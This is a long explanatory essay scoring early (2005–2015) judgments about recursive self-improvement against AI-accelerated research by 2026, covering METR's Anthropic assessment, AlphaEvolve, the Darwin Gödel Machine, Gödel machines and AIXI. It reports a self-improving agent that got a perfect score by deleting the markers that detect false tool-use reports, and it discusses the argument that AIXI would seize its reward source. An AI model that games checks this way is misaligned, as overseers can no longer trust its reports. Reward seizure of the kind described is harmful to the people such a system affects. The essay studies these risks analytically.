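# How accurate early judgments were about which AI systems could improve themselves dangerously, 2005–2015

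## What an early judgment of self-improvement risk claimed, and how it can be checked

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successors, better at producing further improvements. Between 2005 and 2015, a fairly small group of people argued over which programs, designs and laboratories might lead to such a process that humans could no longer control. Some named particular systems, while others thought the whole worry was science fiction. Enough time has passed to compare their judgments with what happened up to late 2026. But a fair comparison must first distinguish the kinds of claim they made, because people who seemed to contradict each other were often making different kinds.

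### Good's argument and its vocabulary

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

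Many people have doubted that a self-improving AI would quickly outstrip everything else, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) noted. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit for work on safe self-improving AI. His paper uses a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a uranium pile. For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy and no single system gets far ahead. One system far outstrips everything else only if k is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly. People at the time also called this last case "FOOM", meaning a rise over weeks or hours.

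In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) worried that a very capable AI could have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive, rather than that robots would rebel as they do in films. A "dangerous" system, in this sense, is one that could improve itself past the point where its makers can stop it.

Much weaker kinds of self-improvement are common. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, pointed out that computer viruses rewrite their own code only to hide, and that genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, get better at a task without improving their ability to improve. A program that speeds up other programs can also be run on itself, but the first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more the gains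 stop. Adding more memory of the same kind doesn't count either, although inventing a faster kind would. As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met the full definition.

A seed AI is a program designed to rewrite itself until it exceeds human intelligence. *Seed AI*, a community encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, lists the Singularity Institute and two small projects, OpenCog and Adaptive AI, as trying to build one, but gives no finished example.

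These arguments also use the terms architecture, content and compute. Architecture is the basic design of an AI system, content is the knowledge or data it holds or learns from, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate on the subject, held that future machines would owe their abilities mainly to content and compute, with architecture a minor addition (Hanson, 2011, in *Debating Yudkowsky*). The disagreement affects whether to watch for a small team with a clever design, as the architecture view implies, or for whoever has the most data and machines, as Hanson's view implies.

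### Who was judging, and what they were looking at

The loudest warnings came from the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and from LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, shared many of the same concerns but expressed them in a more academic style. People building general intelligence in small companies and open-source projects also had opinions about whether their own work was dangerous. A few technology investors also took part. Peter Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute, and both he and Elon Musk invested in the London laboratory DeepMind.

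Most academic AI researchers published nothing about the risk of self-improving AI. The best record of their views is a panel that their professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), ran in 2008 and 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control.

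These judges had a mixed collection of systems in front of them:

- Expert systems reason with rules and facts that people have written down. Cyc, Douglas Lenat's decades-long attempt to give a computer common sense, was the largest project in this spirit.
- Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's, could change its own rules of thumb as it ran. Hanson described it as the system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected.
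- IBM's Watson combined a great many text-processing techniques to answer quiz questions, and in 2011 it beat two champions of the television show *Jeopardy!*
- OpenCog, Adaptive AI and similar projects had small staffs and a design for a whole mind.
- The Gödel machine, a paper design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Yampolskiy counted it among methods that are optimal in theory and that nobody has the computing power to run.
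- Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on data. In 2005 it was a minority interest.

### Three kinds of judgment

Suppose a five-person company in 2008 is building a program called Tabula that works out its own rules from data. A worried visitor might say any of the following.

- "Tabula, as it runs today, could start rewriting itself and get away from its programmers." This is a claim about the present system.
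- "Some program will do that by 2020." This is a dated forecast.
- "Tabula is harmless, but programs that learn their own rules will get there eventually, and programs whose rules people type in will not." This is a claim about the line of design.

The visitor can believe the claim about the line of design and reject the other two. Evidence against one claim is not automatically evidence against the others. If Tabula's company goes bankrupt in 2010 having endangered nobody, the claim about the present system was wrong, but the dated forecast could still come true in the next ten years, and the claim about the line of design is barely weakened.

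Good's own writing shows how easily an argument about self-improving machines can be mixed with a prediction of when they will arrive. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Nobody did, which counts mildly against his sense of timing, since "more probable than not" still allows a substantial chance of the event not happening. The missed date is very little evidence about whether machines that design machines would outpace us. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper makes the same argument but gives no date.

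An earlier paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), also set out a scheme for classifying AI predictions before assessing five famous cases, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

### Keeping score

A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. Calling a dangerous thing dangerous is a hit, and calling it harmless is a miss. Calling a harmless thing dangerous is a false alarm, and calling it harmless is a correct dismissal. Weather forecasters learned in 1884 that the share of hits and correct dismissals in the total is a poor measure of accuracy when danger is rare, because someone who calls everything harmless will still score well.

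That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct dismissals) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

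Finley had real skill, which the percentage hid. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* calculates that 100 tornado forecasts would have caught about two tornadoes by luck alone, and Finley caught 28. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed measuring this skill as the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of periods without tornadoes for which he predicted one. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52, while someone who always predicts no tornado scores exactly zero.

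The same test doesn't work for claims made between 2005 and 2015 about the AI systems of the time. None of those systems was dangerous in the relevant sense, so the left-hand column of the table is empty. Anyone who always answered "not dangerous" was right every time, and anyone who raised even one alarm did worse. Someone who knew nothing about AI could therefore have scored higher than researchers at the Singularity Institute who raised alarms. Peirce's measure can't be calculated here, because its first term divides zero by zero. At most, a record of such claims can show who raised false alarms, not who was skilled at recognizing dangerous systems.

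Dated forecasts have the same problem if the date has passed. For example, a forecast of "not by 2015" was always going to be correct. Forecasts with later dates are more informative, though some will remain unresolved for decades.

For claims about the line of design, the left-hand column is not empty. Deep learning produced the systems that were speeding up AI research itself by 2026, while hand-written rules did not. A judge in 2010 could therefore have been right or wrong about which line to watch, and anyone who dismissed every line was wrong about the most important one. This makes these claims the most valuable of the three kinds. But there were perhaps half a dozen lines of design, far too few for statistics, so assessing the claims depends heavily on the reasons people gave. Speeding up research is also not yet an intelligence explosion, so a correct judgment means only that someone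 picked the line that came closest, and leaves open whether it will end where they feared.

Even a correct dismissal of a line of design also remains open to revision. The core ideas of neural networks date from the mid-1980s, according to *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides by Selman, the AAAI panel's co-chair. They lacked several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Someone checking the dismissals of neural networks in 2005 would have judged nearly all of them correct, but by 2015 would have had to start revising those judgments.

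### Why the marking is hard

Much of what people said is too vague to check. The AAAI panel wanted to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", but its interim report gives no probability or time period. Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, so it is unclear exactly what the others doubted. The worried side was no more precise. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI "may" arrive this century and that an explosion "may" come shortly after. It is hard to think of an event before 2100 that would prove them wrong. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked each camp to state its assumptions about returns formally enough that the historical record could refute some of them.

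Even a careful definition can leave it unclear whether the important case, human scientists using ever better software to build better AI, is self-improvement. Yampolskiy classed it as "indirect" recursive improvement, but added that it isn't really self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stay the same. That reading excludes AI that helps its makers design the next AI, while the broader definition at the start of this section includes it if the help makes the next AI better at helping. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about 2026 and still grade the same early prediction differently.

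Some claims were conditional. In a 2010 paper, the Singularity Institute warned that many designs could look safe at first and yet cause human extinction if developers took them as far as an intelligence explosion. No developer has taken one that far, so the warning can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm, though it may well be true. The same goes for the remark "if it worked, it would be dangerous", which people could make about almost any small project with large ambitions. We can still check how likely the speaker thought the project was to work, but speakers usually left this unsaid. Suppose two people in 2008 both made the remark about Tabula, but one gave the design a one-in-a-million chance of working and the other gave it one in three. Tabula came to nothing, which counts mainly against the second person's estimate.

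A reader who knows that deep learning succeeded will find foresight in any early remark about "learning systems". A remark should count as foresight only if it would have given someone in 2010 a reason to watch neural networks rather than, say, Cyc. Memory also softens old dismissals. In slides from about five years after the panel, Selman acknowledged that the field had not predicted the advance of deep learning. But he recalled the mood of 2009 as a feeling that developments needed careful study without great urgency, and that outside warnings were too alarmist. He left out the "low likelihood" judgment, which a later reader could have checked for accuracy.

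Finally, the record is skewed because people are more likely to write down and repeat surprising statements. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A MIRI dataset of AI forecasts included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but included nothing for Kapor. AI Impacts estimates that such biases shift predictions of when human-level AI would arrive by less than a decade in total, so the record is still useful. Accounts of the field's early history are skewed in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the 1950s, which came from a few prominent voices, while others, such as Claude Shannon, were much more cautious.

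For 2005 to 2015, the record is probably least complete for correct dismissals. A researcher who looked at one of the small general-intelligence projects in 2009 and decided it would never amount to anything had made a sound judgment about a line of design, but very few people wrote such judgments down.

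## How AI systems had come to speed up AI research by 2026

The early judgments can be checked mostly against the history of one line of design, the neural network. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet on two video-game graphics cards. It sorted photographs into a thousand categories with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the best rival in that year's contest. Neural networks were an old method, but earlier ones had lacked AlexNet's training set of over a million labelled pictures and chips fast enough to process it.

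*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) points out that later jumps also combined new data with a new method. Text from the web, together with the transformer (a network design from 2017), produced large language models. Examples of people following instructions and rating answers turned those into chatbots. Models then learned to reason step by step by training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Human researchers, not programs rewriting themselves, found all of these combinations after many dead ends.

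Coding agents came next. These are language models that can run commands, look at the results and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures the tasks such agents can finish by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours.

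### The loop inside a laboratory

In 2026 a researcher can use an AI agent to test whether a change to the training method gives a better model for the same compute. The agent can write the code, launch small training runs, find out why some crashed and compare the results. The researcher decides whether to trust the comparison and whether to include the change in the next large model. That model then serves as a better agent for the next round of experiments. Yampolskiy would have classed this as indirect self-improvement, since people still run the process.

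Anthropic has published the most detail on how much of this work its models do. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

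Anthropic uses a more controlled test of how well AI systems run experiments. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

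Agents have also run a whole project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

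Models remain weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic tried to measure this skill using 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The results show newer models improving on this test, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had chosen badly.

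Anthropic argues that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could keep accelerating even if models never learn to choose good problems. It reasons that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but Anthropic is describing its own product, and several of its strongest results are on tasks where someone had decided in advance how to score the work.

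### What METR measured

On November 5, 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation it had conducted at Anthropic's invitation. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

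METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

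Some of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

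Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

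A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The argument treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the training methods:

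- Growth rates of multiplied quantities add. If compute and better methods each contributed half of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods contributed two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, discovery grows with the square root of labor × compute. With no extra compute, making discovery two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labor.
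- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold. Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and taking the square root relies on an assumption about how research works, so the agreement between the two numbers shouldn't be given too much weight.

None of this evidence gives a value for k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. A laboratory could double its pace once and stay there, with k below 1. Showing that k is above 1 would require a speed-up that keeps growing because of the improvements it produces. Cotra notes that the speed-up from AI must grow just to hold the new pace, because ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. If the speed-up grows faster than that, progress compounds,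 and her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but one year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from.

Even specialists had not expected so large a speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. They had far better evidence than anyone had in 2010, and were looking less than a year ahead.

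### Anthropic's threshold

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through successive versions. On November 2 the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it wrote that it had met it.

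The policy's threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing this. The other way is a doubling in the pace of progress. For the doubling to count, AI's contribution to research must plausibly explain a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

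Anthropic can meet this second condition by observing a doubling or by expecting one. It relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic describes much of the evidence in the filing as "derived from lagging indicators", and Zinner argues that this is why counting expectations matters. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

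Others thought the observed evidence might already be enough. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward it not having been crossed by July. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low. Anthropic's public risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97.

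Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast, but it would be hard to score because, as Zinner notes, the filing omits which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two systems from 2025 look more like what people had in mind in 2008, because software in them repeatedly edits software with no person approving each step. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve that May. It works as follows:

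1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve picks promising earlier versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini language models.
3. The models propose edits.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, scores them and stores the promising ones for later rounds.

Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future AI chip and found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. It made one of the central calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had helped to build the model its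 successor would run on. But a 1% saving contributes very little to further self-improvement, and a person had to write the scoring function. Weston and Foerster class AlphaEvolve as a system that modifies algorithms, and treat recursive self-improvement as a separate category that was still theoretical when they wrote.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a system of coding agents that edit their own programs. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each rewrite instead of requiring a proof that the rewrite helps. It begins with one agent, a fixed language model plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round the system selects a parent from its archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines its past failures and edits its own program. The system tests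 the resulting child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Mediocre agents stay in the archive because a much better agent may later descend from one of them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a method of generating several solutions and choosing among them. In another experiment, meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false reports.

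The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its language model or the procedure that selected parents and kept the archive. Several successors loosen the second restriction or change how selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This measure is closer to the definition of recursive self-improvement, because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be bad at producing better agents. Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, builds and changes its own tools while working on a problem. Hyperagents, from 2026, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, with gains in several domains, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

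### The imagined loop and the actual one

Compared with the scenario of one small program that takes off on its own, the record up to late 2026 looks like this:

| | The scenario of 2005–2015 | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | A small project, perhaps in a basement | Large laboratories with large amounts of compute |
| What changes | The program's own code and design | Training methods, data, code and chips, and through them the next model |
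| Who chooses the direction | The program | Mostly people |
| How fast | Days or weeks, in the extreme version | About twice the earlier pace, measured over a year |

Good's central idea that machines would help design better machines has come true in part. AI now does much of the work of building AI, and at Anthropic it has probably sped up progress. The extreme version, in which a small, isolated project produces a program that rewrites itself and overtakes everyone else within days, has not happened. The systems that do rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have so far made modest gains, and they depend on language models that large laboratories built by other means. Someone in 2010 who watched only for self-rewriting programs would have missed the more important developments at those laboratories.

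People still choose the direction of the research, which is the biggest remaining difference between the two columns, but that could change. Anthropic says that a system able to design and develop its own successor without people does not exist yet and is not inevitable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Even that would take a large company years of work, but it would remove the difference.

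### Whether to keep people in the loop

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta's AI research laboratory, think developers should aim to keep people involved in AI research. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers train and test AI specifically for its ability to do research with humans, from choosing problems to analyzing errors. They expect this to be faster than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI is not mature enough to improve itself alone. They also expect it to be safer, because an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, while researchers who take part at every step have chances to correct it.

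The claim about speed seems the weaker of the two. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and a laboratory racing its competitors would then be tempted to drop the review. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to lead eventually to a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their proposal would change how people reach superintelligence and how much they understand by then, but the resulting system would still need to be safe.

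Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, has co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to pursue self-improving AI. He and Foerster also co-authored a 2026 *Nature* paper on automating AI research from end to end, listed in *Jeff Clune CV*, so people who hold the two positions have worked together. Clune says he has lost sleep over the dangers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for going ahead. First, superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he expects someone to build self-improving AI anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Third, the same methods can make AI safer, for example by automatically finding and fixing dangerous behavior in models.

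Clune's argument depends heavily on the second reason, which he states as a belief without arguing for it. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, another company working on it could make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down for roughly this reason in September 2026, when his company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. He wrote that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

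## Arguments from theory about which designs would improve themselves

Between 2005 and 2015 no AI system was speeding up AI research, so people who wanted to know which designs might eventually do so had to argue from theory. Some studied complete designs that existed only on paper, mainly the Gödel machine and AIXI. Others made arguments about any system that could improve itself, whatever its architecture.

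### The Gödel machine

Most learning programs have a part that people wrote and that the program cannot change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, wanted to remove this restriction and leave all the work of improvement to the machine. His design starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function (a formula that scores how well things go over the machine's lifetime). It works as follows:

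1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite, which may change any of the software, including the proof searcher.
2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite and continues with the new software.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the software alone therefore shows that it is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber called each rewrite globally optimal. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one.

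Schmidhuber argued more than once, including in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, that if no provably useful rewrite of a Gödel machine exists, then "humans will not find one either". But people rarely improve software by proving things about it. The transformer's inventors built it and compared its results with those of earlier neural networks, without any proof that it would do better. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. In his example of an easy proof, a robot with an empty fridge at 8 pm can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, because the shops close at 8:30. It would be much harder to prove that a different learning method will earn more reward over the next fifty years.

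The optimality theorem guarantees that each rewrite is worth making, but not how many there will be or how soon the first will come. The 2006 version of the paper ends with the open question of which theorems to give the machine in advance so that a practical version could get started. Schmidhuber had earlier built learners that changed themselves without proofs, measured whether reward then came in faster, and undid the changes that hadn't helped. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but testing changes has done better in practice than proving their value, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

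The Gödel machine could look dangerous or safe. Among the useful changes it might make to itself, Schmidhuber listed spending 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. People at the Singularity Institute worried about this sort of behavior. But they also liked the idea of a machine that proves its changes correct, because it could improve itself without drifting from its original goals. Yudkowsky expected such proofs to slow a careful project considerably compared with less careful competitors.

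### AIXI and the version that ran

Marcus Hutter, who did some of his work on a research grant of Schmidhuber's, asked how an agent should act if computing power were unlimited. His answer, AIXI, is a formula rather than a program. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. At each step the formula requires it to:

1. Take every computer program that, given the agent's past actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far.
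2. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict the total reward from every possible way of acting, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
4. Take the first action of the best one, and repeat after the next observation.

For example, suppose AIXI has received a reward of 1 four times in a row. The program "always give 1" is shorter than "give 1 four times, then 0", so AIXI assigns a higher probability to another 1 than to a 0. Hutter proved that AIXI quickly learns to predict any environment that a computer program could produce.

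No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most *l* bits, but it may have to run 2^*l* programs before each action. At 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that is more than 10^30 programs.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It replaced the set of all possible programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit of experience from at most the last 96 bits. The agent sampled a few hundred possible futures instead of looking ahead through all of them.

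The agent began each problem without knowing the rules. With enough experience it came close to the best possible play on eight small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and a poker game with a three-card deck. It needed 500,000 turns for tic-tac-toe and five million for the poker. In a much larger problem, a version of Pacman in which it could sense only its immediate surroundings, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching.

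Veness and colleagues were optimistic that more compute would help, but they thought it unrealistic to expect their version of AIXI to handle real images or sound. Others have continued the work. For instance, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) changes the learning method so that people can supply background knowledge in logical form. The agents that were speeding up AI research by 2026 came from language models rather than from this work.

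The main warning about AIXI concerned its goals. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that anyone who read the equations carefully would see that AIXI would try to take control of the source of its reward. He added that Hutter, after talking with Singularity Institute staff, had come to agree that it would kill its users in the process. The warning was about what would happen if someone could run AIXI, so the agent that played Pacman is not evidence for or against it.

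However, AIXI is a poor model of self-improvement. Yudkowsky also noted that the formula treats the agent as separate from the world it predicts, so AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. An agent that does not include its own code in its model of the world has no reason to improve that code. The approximation learned about its environment but did not change the learning and search methods its programmers had written.

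### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Neither design shows how far self-improvement would go. Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns on investment, measured by his multiplier k. In the simplest case k has a fixed value, r. One initial improvement leads to r more of the same size, those lead to r² more, and so on:

total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is below 1

| r | Total improvement, counting the first as 1 |
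|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Increasing r by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the total ten times as large. Someone who estimated r to within 10%, which would be very good for a quantity of this kind, could not tell a modest gain from an unlimited one.

Even an r above 1 doesn't imply an explosion within days. At r = 1.1, each round of improvements is 10% larger than the last, so the rounds double in size about every seven steps. That takes about seven hours if each step takes an hour, but seven years if each step means training a new model for a year. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow enough for Enrico Fermi to shut the reactor down because the reaction depended on a small share of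 neutrons that come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi had calculated how many layers of uranium and graphite the reactor needed, and he was right. He could do this because physicists understood how neutrons behave in those materials. Nobody could do the same for an AI design, for several reasons:

- r depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, and a program's code doesn't contain that information.
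- It changes along the way. Easy improvements run out, but a more capable program can also find harder ones.
- It depends on things outside the program, such as compute, data and the people working on it. A neural network that sorted photographs in 2012 contributed nothing to designing its successor, while much larger networks from the same line of design were doing so by 2026.

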